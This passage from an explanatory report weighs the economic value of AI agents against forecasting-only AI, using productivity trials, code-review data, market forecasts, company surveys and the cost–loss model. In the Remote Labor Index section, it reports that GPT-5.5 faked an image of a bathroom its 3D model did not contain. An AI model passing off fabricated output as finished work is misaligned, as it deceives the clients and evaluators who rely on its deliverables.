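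| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Supervised agents raised releases by twice as much as suggestions did, but both effects are small next to the extra code. Added together, the effects of the three tools come to about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI, because developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Those who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits.

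Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A, the next stage's output rises by this factor:

gain = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, and ρ depends on how well extra material from the earlier stage can replace effort at the next. When ρ is −1, the formula is Amdahl's law with θ in place of f and A in place of s.

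Extra code appears to be a poor substitute for people's effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ at 0.9 and a tenfold increase in code, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 5.3, but the formula with ρ at −3 gives only 2.1. Even unlimited code would barely raise that gain. The model holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, so a company could do better if its programmers used the time they saved to work on reviews and releases.

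Randomized evidence on agents is harder to collect. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in early 2025, but that result is out of date. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero.

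METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, although METR paid $50 an hour. These choices weaken the experiment but are good evidence of how much some programmers value the tools.

### The cost of checking

Agents produce work faster than people can check it. Dubach reports data that the company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in June 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91% and bugs rose 9%. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the 91% as an increase in review time per pull request. If so, total review time nearly quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8), although such data may include time a change spent waiting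 for a reviewer.

Other evidence suggests a smaller burden for each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If each round takes equally long, an hour of review becomes an hour and seven minutes, far less than the 6.1 hours that would cancel the agent's advantage in the ten-hour task.

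*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied attract more comments. The faster merging does not prove that the agents' work is better, because developers may give agents simpler tasks. The study suggests this is one reason projects merge work from OpenAI's Codex especially quickly.

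An agent can save one person time while leaving someone else to check its work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries and found that most did not reject AI-written changes on principle. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether the person submitting it had explained it, tested it and would take responsibility for it. Otherwise the reviewer has to do that work. An agent that one person buys can therefore create more work for a volunteer who maintains an open-source project.

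Developers increasingly use AI to help with the checking. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study that Cursor and Sarkar ran at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Messages to Cursor's AI rose 44% per user. Messages about code review rose 51% and those about documentation 62%, while those about the look of a program's screens rose only 15%. As developers produced more code, they had more to review and document, and Cursor also sold help with that work.

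On many projects, agents now review each other's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects. Only about 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone had reviewed 59% of those, and people alone 10%. People may have read other pull requests without leaving a comment.

AI review is cheap, but it misses many faulty changes. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a system for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort performed best and still accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 78%. An Opus review cost an average of about nine cents across the effort settings.

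The stricter standard may have been unfair for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, because the tests they failed may have required something the original request did not. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable.

Shen and colleagues report that about 17% of the agents' Django changes that pass the standard tests fail the stricter ones. In every thousand such changes, about 167 would be wrong, and a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong changes would let through about 75 of them. A company that can't tolerate those errors still needs a person or a better predictor of whether a change is correct, so companies that run agents could be among the customers for predictors. Scientist AI's planned guardrail would do a similar job, but it would estimate harm rather than whether the code works.

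### Where advice is enough

In some work, deciding takes most of the time. If the ten-hour task required nine hours of deciding and one of doing, perfect advice would leave one hour of work, while the agent and its reviewer would still need 1.9 hours. Choosing a supplier or deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, for example, can take weeks of analysis and then only a signature. Advice also suits decisions that depend on something the person knows and the AI does not, because in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, the combination of person and AI did best when the person was better than the AI.

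But scarce judgment can also make agents more valuable. In Sarkar's study, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted 6% more of the agent's code and were more likely to ask for a plan before any code. A customer with good judgment can use it to direct an agent as well as to assess advice.

Law and liability can also keep people in the process, as in surgery and court appearances. Some software projects have written their own AI policies. Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found them in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. Suppose that, in the ten-hour task, a rule reserves five of the seven hours of doing for a person. An agent could do the remaining five hours of the task in half an hour, for a total of 5.5 hours. Perfect advice would still leave seven hours of work, so the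 agent's lead would be much smaller than before.

A rule that requires only a signature does much less to protect the market for advice, because signing can take seconds. Gwern suggests that staff shortages and operational pressure are already turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.

Ordinary software can carry out some decisions without an agent. The distributor could write a program that books the other port whenever the predicted saving exceeds the extra freight cost. If the program takes 40 hours to write and then does the seven hours of work almost instantly, it saves time overall after six tasks compared with doing the work by hand, and after 22 compared with an agent that needs 1.9 hours each time. Such a program suits frequent, uniform decisions, but not a week in which the carrier cancels a sailing and the warehouse is full.

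In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom argues that the economy contains far too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that many of these tasks would change before the software was ready. Coding agents make such software cheaper to write, but a world that allowed only predictors would not have those agents.

YouTube shows that an agent can be worth more than a predictor even when ordinary software already does all the execution. The site used to choose recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to REINFORCE, a method that learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. According to Gwern, its lead author at YouTube said in a 2019 talk that this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the new system took account of how each recommendation affected what people did later. The switch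 saved no human labor, since software was already choosing and displaying the videos. The gain came from letting users' reactions train the system, which the 2026 version of Scientist AI forbids.

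## Forecasts for the agent market and what deployments have returned

Forecasters expect spending on agents to multiply by 2030, yet most companies that use AI can't identify any effect on their profits. If agents earn little for the companies that buy them, their lead over products that only answer questions may shrink. But a poor return on agents would not make those products a better purchase, and few studies compare the two.

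### What an agent forecast counts

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, publishes many of the best-known forecasts. It counts assistants and agents separately, but sellers have a reason to blur the distinction. Gartner (2025) estimated in June that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. Many others had renamed a chatbot or an older automation product, a practice Gartner calls "agent washing". A forecaster who accepts sellers' labels will report growth in agents even if customers delegate no more work to AI.

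Real agents may also have little autonomy. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in mid-2025 and found that 75% were testing or introducing some kind of agent, but only 15% were even considering one that worked without human oversight.

A forecaster also has to decide how much of a product's price to count. Suppose the appliance distributor pays $50,000 for warehouse software and $3,000 extra for an agent inside it. A narrow estimate includes only the $3,000, while a broad one might include all $53,000. Some forecasts instead measure the value agents create, such as hours saved.

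These choices can greatly change the estimate. Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup of agentic AI forecasts and market estimates, 2026* (2026) lists an estimate from the consulting firm Deloitte of $8.5 billion for the 2026 market. Gartner's figure for the same year, which includes agent features in other business software, is $201.9 billion, about 24 times as much.

Market research firms often present their forecasts as a starting figure and a constant growth rate. MarketsandMarkets starts with $7.06 billion in 2025 and assumes growth of 44.6% a year until 2032:

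$7.06 billion × 1.446⁷ ≈ $93 billion

At 35% annual growth, the market would reach $58 billion. The starting figure looks too low, unless MarketsandMarkets excludes AI developers' own coding agents. It implies a market of $10.2 billion in 2026, but Menlo Ventures estimates annual spending on those coding agents alone at $24 billion. Even half of that would exceed the forecast for every kind of agent.

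Two Gartner forecasts for AI agents are hard to compare because they can't be measuring the same thing. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) projected that, in the best case, agents would bring in over $450 billion by 2035, about 30% of revenue from business applications, up from 2% in 2025. Its July 2026 forecast has spending on agents within business software rising from $88.2 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026). The first forecast implies total application revenue of about $1.5 trillion in 2035. Even 2% of that total, which is much larger than the 2025 market, would be about $30 billion, less than the $88.2 billion in the second forecast for 2025.

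The July forecast also covers chatbots and assistants within business software. Gartner expects spending on them to peak at $272.6 billion in 2027, then fall to $205.8 billion in 2030, slightly above its 2025 level. These figures are surprisingly large, since Menlo estimates all business spending on the use of AI at $177 billion. Gartner presumably counts a lot of software that companies would buy with or without a chatbot.

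The predicted fall is bad news for companies that sell only answers, but customers may keep paying for answers as part of products that do more. If a software company upgrades its chatbot to issue refunds as well, a forecaster may start counting it as an agent instead of a chatbot, even though customers can still ask it the same questions.

Some of the spending on agents would also replace existing spending on software. Gartner (2026) estimated in July that agents put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about a fifth of total spending on subscription applications. If an agent can update three programs by itself, fewer employees need accounts in each.

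### Predictions that can already be checked

In September 2025, Gartner expected AI spending to total just over $2 trillion in 2026. It raised that forecast to $2.52 trillion in January, $2.59 trillion in May and $2.67 trillion in July, about a third more than the original. The increase is weak evidence of demand for agents, because Gartner (2026) attributes over 45% of spending to infrastructure, much of it servers that cloud companies buy in anticipation of future use. The total also counts some chips twice, once on their own and once inside a server.

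Gartner's best-known pessimistic prediction, made in June 2025, is that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Gartner cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, in which 19% said their organizations had invested significantly in agents and 42% said cautiously. The poll measured investment, not cancellations, so the 40% is Gartner's own judgment.

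Companies can profit from agents even if they cancel many of them. A company that tries ten agents at $20,000 each, cancels four and earns $300,000 from one of the others still makes a profit.

Gartner also predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The best available evidence is about companies rather than applications. *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Gartner's forecast could still be right, because an application can include an agent that nobody uses.

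Managers have overestimated how often AI would reduce their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had done so, and 39% now expect a reduction.

### From announced deals to paid use

Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, launched Agentforce in October 2024 at $2 per conversation. By February 2025 it had announced 5,000 deals, of which 3,000 were paid. By December 2025 it had more than 18,500 deals, including 9,500 paid ones, so the paid share had fallen from 60% to about 51%. Free deals let customers try the product, but including them makes the total number of deals a poor guide to revenue.

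Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of current contracts, was about $540 million in December 2025. That is roughly $57,000 per paid deal and a little over 1% of Salesforce's total revenue. At the launch price, $57,000 pays for about 78 conversations a day, which is a real customer service operation but not a large one. (Salesforce has since added other ways to pay, including 10 cents per action.)

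Contract values don't show how much customers use the agents, or for what. As with Intercom's Fin, part of what customers buy as an agent is software that answers questions well.

### What companies say they have gained

McKinsey asked buyers about the financial results of AI in an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from May 4 to June 8, 2026. It weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organization's operating profit, compared with 39% a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Just 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its effect as significant, and McKinsey calls their organizations high performers.

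Over the same year, the share of organizations scaling up AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%, but this did not lead to more reports of profit within that year.

These figures are respondents' opinions, not audited accounts. A salesperson who answers the survey may not know whether AI affected profit, and even a finance director has to guess what profit would have been without it. The other 63% did not necessarily lose money on AI, since they can include people who saw no effect or didn't know.

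Economists who survey companies have found even less. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

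Layoffs are not good evidence of a return either. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at large companies that were testing or using agents or other automation. About 80% reported cutting staff, but companies with high returns had cut staff about as often as companies with modest or negative returns.

Results for individual projects are mixed. Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure about their uses of AI. They said that 28% fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, while 20% failed outright, which leaves about half in between. An earlier Gartner survey (2025) covered agents specifically. Of the marketing technology managers who were testing or using them, 45% thought vendors' agents had not delivered the promised business results.

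### How much faster people work

METR's trials avoid part of this problem by timing people at work, but their margins of error are wide. The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown in early 2025 ran from 2% to 39%. For the developers who returned later that year, the interval ran from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase. The second trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals to take part.

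Developers often do other work while an agent runs, and may run several agents at once. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends only ten minutes directing it, it is unclear whether the task took an hour or ten minutes. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who worked this way.

METR's latest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a big improvement between two models released in the same year. But the trial covered only one task, and every participant used AI,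 so it doesn't measure the total gain from using AI.

Faster work is not always more valuable, also. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks they previously wouldn't have bothered with. For example, a researcher might get an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, even though the project hardly needs one.

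Even the lower estimates may be too high. Participants in METR's early trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can do a whole job that someone once paid a freelancer to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from the hiring site Upwork and include building plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was about $633. The test leaves out physical work and jobs that require talking to the client.

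Each agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. When the index launched, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

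That is a sixfold increase in less than a year, but it would not yet make the agent a bargain for every job. Suppose a client tries it on all the projects, and the ones it completes are worth the average $633. The expected value of an attempt is then:

0.158 × $633 ≈ $100

The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, but it did not always spend that much. If an attempt costs more than $100, the client loses money, even before paying anyone to check the result. The client would do much better by knowing in advance which jobs the agent can finish. Choosing projects that take people less time doesn't help, because agents did no better on them.

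AI was also bad at judging the finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. The automated judge then passed 18.8% of the projects by Claude Opus 4.8, while people passed 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

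Newer models would probably score higher. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available points on average. That score can't be compared with Fable 5's 15.8%, because an agent can earn points for work that a client would still reject.

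Clients continue to hire freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit from demand for such projects, but the finding is consistent with the index, in which agents still fail most complete projects.

### Jobs in call centers

Call centers are a useful check because companies have used AI for customer service for years, and much of the work is short, similar conversations. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

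A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is a real change after a decade of growth, but it is far from mass replacement. The fall is also uneven across countries. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that, according to the Philippine industry association, the country's contact centers and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Some of the jobs lost in rich countries may have moved to lower-cost countries.

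Even if AI caused the whole decline, agents would not account for all of it, because a chatbot that explains how to return a toaster can prevent a phone call just as well as an agent that processes the return.

### Why revenue can grow without visible returns

AI companies' accounts show that their revenue is growing very fast, while most of their customers report little or no profit from AI. Both can be true, partly because surveys count each customer equally, regardless of how much it spends. If five companies each spent $10 million on coding agents and earned a good return, while 95 others each spent $50,000 on experiments and earned nothing, a survey would find that 95% of buyers had no return. The other five buyers would supply 91% of the revenue ($50 million of $54.75 million).

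The real market has some of this concentration. Coding is the largest category of business applications in Menlo's estimates, and a few very large customers matter a great deal to Anthropic. In McKinsey's survey, high performers were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, so they would presumably buy more if the price fell.

A company can also keep paying for experiments before it knows whether they work. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organizations to spend more on AI over the next year, while only 37% had seen any profit from it. These organizations may fear falling behind a competitor. Vendors could lose the revenue from this spending if the experiments keep failing.

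Returns can also take time, because companies often have to reorganize work before an agent saves much. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. Redesign may raise profits, or profitable companies may find redesign easier to afford. If redesign does raise profits, a survey taken a few months after a company buys an agent will miss most of the benefit.

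Some gains from AI don't raise the employer's profit. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But if an employee finishes a report an hour early and the employer neither cuts costs nor sells more, profit doesn't rise. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools that month. METR treats this as weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and it had to estimate salaries, but the result suggests that workers get some benefit that doesn't appear in profits.

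Other gains are too small to notice. Suppose the distributor makes a profit of $2 million a year and rebooks 2,000 shipments. If an agent rebooks each shipment for $2 and a clerk would cost $8, the agent would add $12,000, or 0.6%, to profit. That is three times the $4,000 spent on the agent, but the finance director could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made no difference. The forecasts behind those rebookings would be worth $60,000 before the cost of the clerk, or 3% of profit, which is still too little to make the distributor one of McKinsey's high performers.

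### Studies that separate answers from agents

None of this shows that a company would have earned more by buying AI that only answers questions. McKinsey's 37% covers every kind of AI, and respondents were more than twice as likely to be scaling up chatbots across the organization (47%) as agents (about 20%). Disappointing returns could therefore be due to chatbots as much as to agents.

In the survey, 77% of high performers were scaling up chatbots, against 45% of the others. For agents other than coding agents, the shares were 40% and 15%. High performers were 2.7 times as likely as the others to be scaling up these agents and 1.7 times as likely to be scaling up chatbots, but the gap in percentage points was larger for chatbots, at 32 against 25. The survey had only 92 high performers, and many used both products, so the comparison can't show which one produced the profit.

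*The GenAI Divide* (2025) became famous for reporting that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It came from Project NANDA, an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 public AI projects.

The 95% failure figure was for AI tools built for particular tasks. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had used one successfully. Critics objected that the failures include companies that never tried a tool. A quarter of the companies that tried one succeeded. The sample was also small and far from random, and "success" depended largely on what users and managers said about productivity or profit.

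General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organizations trying them and 40% adopting them, a success rate of 80%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the one for task-specific tools, which had to meet a stricter definition of success. Chatbots are also easy to adopt, since employees can just start typing. The report is better evidence of how hard it is to fit software into a company's work than of whether answers or actions are more profitable, and not all of the specialized tools were agents.

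Where researchers have measured the effects of chatbots directly, the financial gains are also small. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Users, who mostly turned to chatbots for answers, reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out average changes of more than about 2%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so today's better models may have larger effects.

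The most careful direct comparison of assistants and agents is in software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted coding assistants and agents at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at companies that had just adopted a tool with changes at companies that had not yet adopted it. They estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately.

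Both tools made people more productive at writing code, but neither raised the amount of finished software by as much. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern. Longer reviews and more requests for revisions partly explain the gap for agents. Chen and Stratton measured work and employment, not profit. A coding assistant that writes the next few lines also differs from a system that only gives explanations and probabilities.

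## What a calibrated probability is worth to a buyer

A forecast has commercial value when it leads someone to a better decision. Economists call the expected improvement the value of information, and a sensible buyer will normally pay no more than that. Meteorologists calculate it with the cost–loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to 1922.

### The cost–loss model

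Suppose the appliance distributor has a warehouse beside a river that floods in 10% of weeks during the wet season. Moving the stock to higher ground costs $20,000 (C) and prevents all damage. If the firm leaves the stock in place and the river floods, it loses $100,000 (L).

If the probability of a flood is p, leaving the stock costs pL on average, while moving it costs C whether or not it floods. The firm should therefore move the stock whenever p is greater than C/L, which is 20% here.

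Without a forecast, the firm knows only the base rate of floods, 10% of weeks. Moving the stock every week costs $20,000 a week and never moving it costs an average of $10,000, so the firm never moves it. With perfect foresight, it would move the stock only before a flood, at an average cost of $2,000 a week. A forecast can therefore save the firm at most $8,000 a week on average.

Now suppose the firm buys a calibrated forecast. In 15% of weeks the forecast is 50%, and in the other 85% it is about 3% (2.94%, which keeps the average at 10%). The firm moves the stock only in the 50% weeks:

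0.15 × $20,000 + 0.85 × 0.0294 × $100,000 = $3,000 + $2,500 = $5,500

The forecast is worth $4,500 a week, or 56% of what a perfect forecast would be worth. Half of the moves are unnecessary, but an unnecessary move wastes $20,000, while moving the stock before a flood saves $80,000.

With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

value = min(C, bL) − average of min(C, pL)

The value of a calibrated forecast is never negative, because a buyer can always carry on as before. But it varies a lot between buyers. The table shows how much the same forecast is worth per week at different costs of moving the stock.

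| Cost of moving (C) | C/L | Cost without forecast | Cost with forecast | Value of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.02 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $3,000 | 0.03 | $3,000 | $2,950 | $50 |
| $10,000 | 0.10 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.20 | $10,000 | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| $40,000 | 0.40 | $10,000 | $8,500 | $1,500 |
| $60,000 | 0.60 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

If moving the stock costs $2,000, the firm moves it even when the risk is 3%. If moving it costs $60,000, the firm leaves it even when the risk is 50%. The forecast is worth nothing in either case, however accurate it is, because it doesn't change the decision. It is worth most when the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) equals the base rate, because without the forecast the firm would have no reason to prefer either choice.

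Many real buyers have low cost-loss ratios. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A buyer with the raisin growers' ratio would gain only $50 a week from the flood forecast. That buyer needs a forecast that distinguishes a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which is harder to produce and much harder to check.

Probabilities are useful to more buyers than yes-or-no answers are, because a yes-or-no answer applies the same threshold to everyone. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tested this on forecasts of unusually warm temperatures a day ahead. A single forecast helped users whose cost-loss ratio (the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they prevent) was between 0.06 and 0.56, while probabilities helped those between 0.01 and 0.71. For the users who gained most, probabilities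 provided about 70% of the value of a perfect forecast one day ahead, but only about 26% ten days ahead.

### Where the model is too simple

The flood example assumes that protection always works. When an action only reduces the risk, the buyer needs the probability of a loss under each option. In the example of the distributor's late shipments, switching to another port cost $30 and a delay cost $400, so switching was worthwhile if it reduced the risk of delay by more than 7.5 percentage points.

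AI forecasters are weaker at conditional questions. Alexander, a blogger who often covers forecasting, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it did significantly worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that AI probably still trails the best people on those.

Even a correct conditional probability can mislead a buyer. If importers use the other port mainly in bad weather, shipments through it will often be late, even if switching to it reduces delays. The buyer needs to know how switching affects delays, which Scientist AI's theories of cause and effect are supposed to show.

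The model also assumes that the buyer cares only about average cost. A firm that would go bankrupt after one flood should move its stock even when the probability of a flood is well below 20%. Richardson handles such cases by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the buyer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast of 10% every week would be perfectly calibrated for the warehouse, because floods happen in 10% of weeks. But it would never reach the firm's 20% threshold and would only repeat what the firm already knows. To be worth money, a forecast also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities when the event is going to happen than when it isn't.

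Better calibration does not guarantee better overall accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared AI models with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. All the models tested were better calibrated than the market prices, but the leading models were only about as accurate overall.

Poor calibration can be expensive, though. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of flooding in 15% of weeks, but floods are no more common in those weeks than in others. On average, a firm that trusts it spends $3,000 a week on moving stock and still loses $8,500 a week to floods. The total of $11,500 is $1,500 more than it would pay with no forecast.

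A buyer with good records can often correct poor calibration. If floods follow half of the forecasts of 15%, the firm can learn to read 15% as 50%. Richardson recommends such relabeling for forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Relabeling can't add discrimination, so discrimination is usually the scarcer part of the product. Calibration is worth more for new or rare questions, where the buyer has no records to use for corrections.

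### Paying for honest probabilities

A forecaster can have reasons to misstate a probability, such as fear of blame for missing a flood. A scoring rule scores each forecast once the outcome is known, and a buyer can link payment to the score. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports r, the expected score is:

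q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals q. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting zero. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Brier score relates to the cost–loss model. The score averages the cost of bad decisions over buyers with every possible C/L, giving each ratio equal weight. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.09, while the flood forecast scores about 0.062, which is 31% of the way to a perfect score of 0. A group of buyers spread evenly across all the ratios would therefore get 31% of the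 value of perfect foresight, compared with 56% for the distributor.

Real buyers' ratios aren't spread evenly. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1. It weights decisions at a ratio of 0.03 more than eight times as heavily as those at 0.5, so it may suit the raisin growers better. A buyer can also design a rule around one decision. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that almost any decision problem yields a proper rule if the score is the loss someone would suffer by acting on the forecast.

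### Why sellers receive so little

A seller who could charge the distributor the full $4,500 a week would have a good business. One obstacle is that a forecast is easy to copy. If 100 firms along the river face the same risk and costs, the forecast is worth $450,000 a week to them together, but the first buyer can pass it on with a phone call. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that any buyer can break the seller's monopoly in this way. Using information also tends to reveal it, since neighbors who see the distributor's trucks carrying stock uphill can guess why.

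Buyers also can't inspect a forecast before they pay, because once the distributor has seen the 50%, it no longer needs to buy it. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Buyers may instead judge a forecast by what similar information has been worth to them on average, and this can drive out the best sellers, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes. Suppose one seller's forecasts are worth $4,500 a week and another's $500, and buyers can't tell them apart. They will pay at most the average, $2,500. If the better forecasts cost $3,000 a week to produce, their seller leaves the market, and buyers will then pay no more than $500.

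*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) proposes avoiding the paradox by having an AI agent inspect the information for the buyer, decide whether to purchase it, and forget it if it decides not to. An agent acting for the distributor would buy only in the 50% weeks, when the forecast saves an average of $30,000. But *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) objects that the agent may not know other facts that affect the information's value, such as that the firm had already emptied half the warehouse.

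A track record would also help, but it takes a long time to build. The distributor's saving is zero in most weeks, and it ranges from a loss of $20,000 after a false alarm to a gain of $80,000 after a well-timed move. If the weeks are independent, the standard deviation is about $22,100. For the average saving to reach twice its standard error, the firm needs:

(2 × $22,100 / $4,500)² ≈ 97 weeks

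With a 20-week wet season, that takes almost five years, and it shows only that the forecast has some value. Estimating the weekly saving to within $500 would take roughly 7,800 weeks.

A seller who answers thousands of questions can build a record much faster, but the best forecasters are still hard to tell apart. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. According to *The copier line*, the institute's test for Cassi, a leading AI forecaster, gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. A buyer who can't see a difference in quality has little reason to pay more for one forecaster than another.

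Buyers will also pay only for an improvement on what they can get free. If a public flood warning already saves the distributor $4,000 a week, a private forecast that saves $4,500 is worth $500 a week. Where a prediction market exists, that improvement is hard to make. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown.

AI makes forecasts cheaper, which helps buyers but makes it harder for sellers to keep prices high. A team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes. He also estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialist forecasting companies.

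### Trading on a forecast instead of selling it

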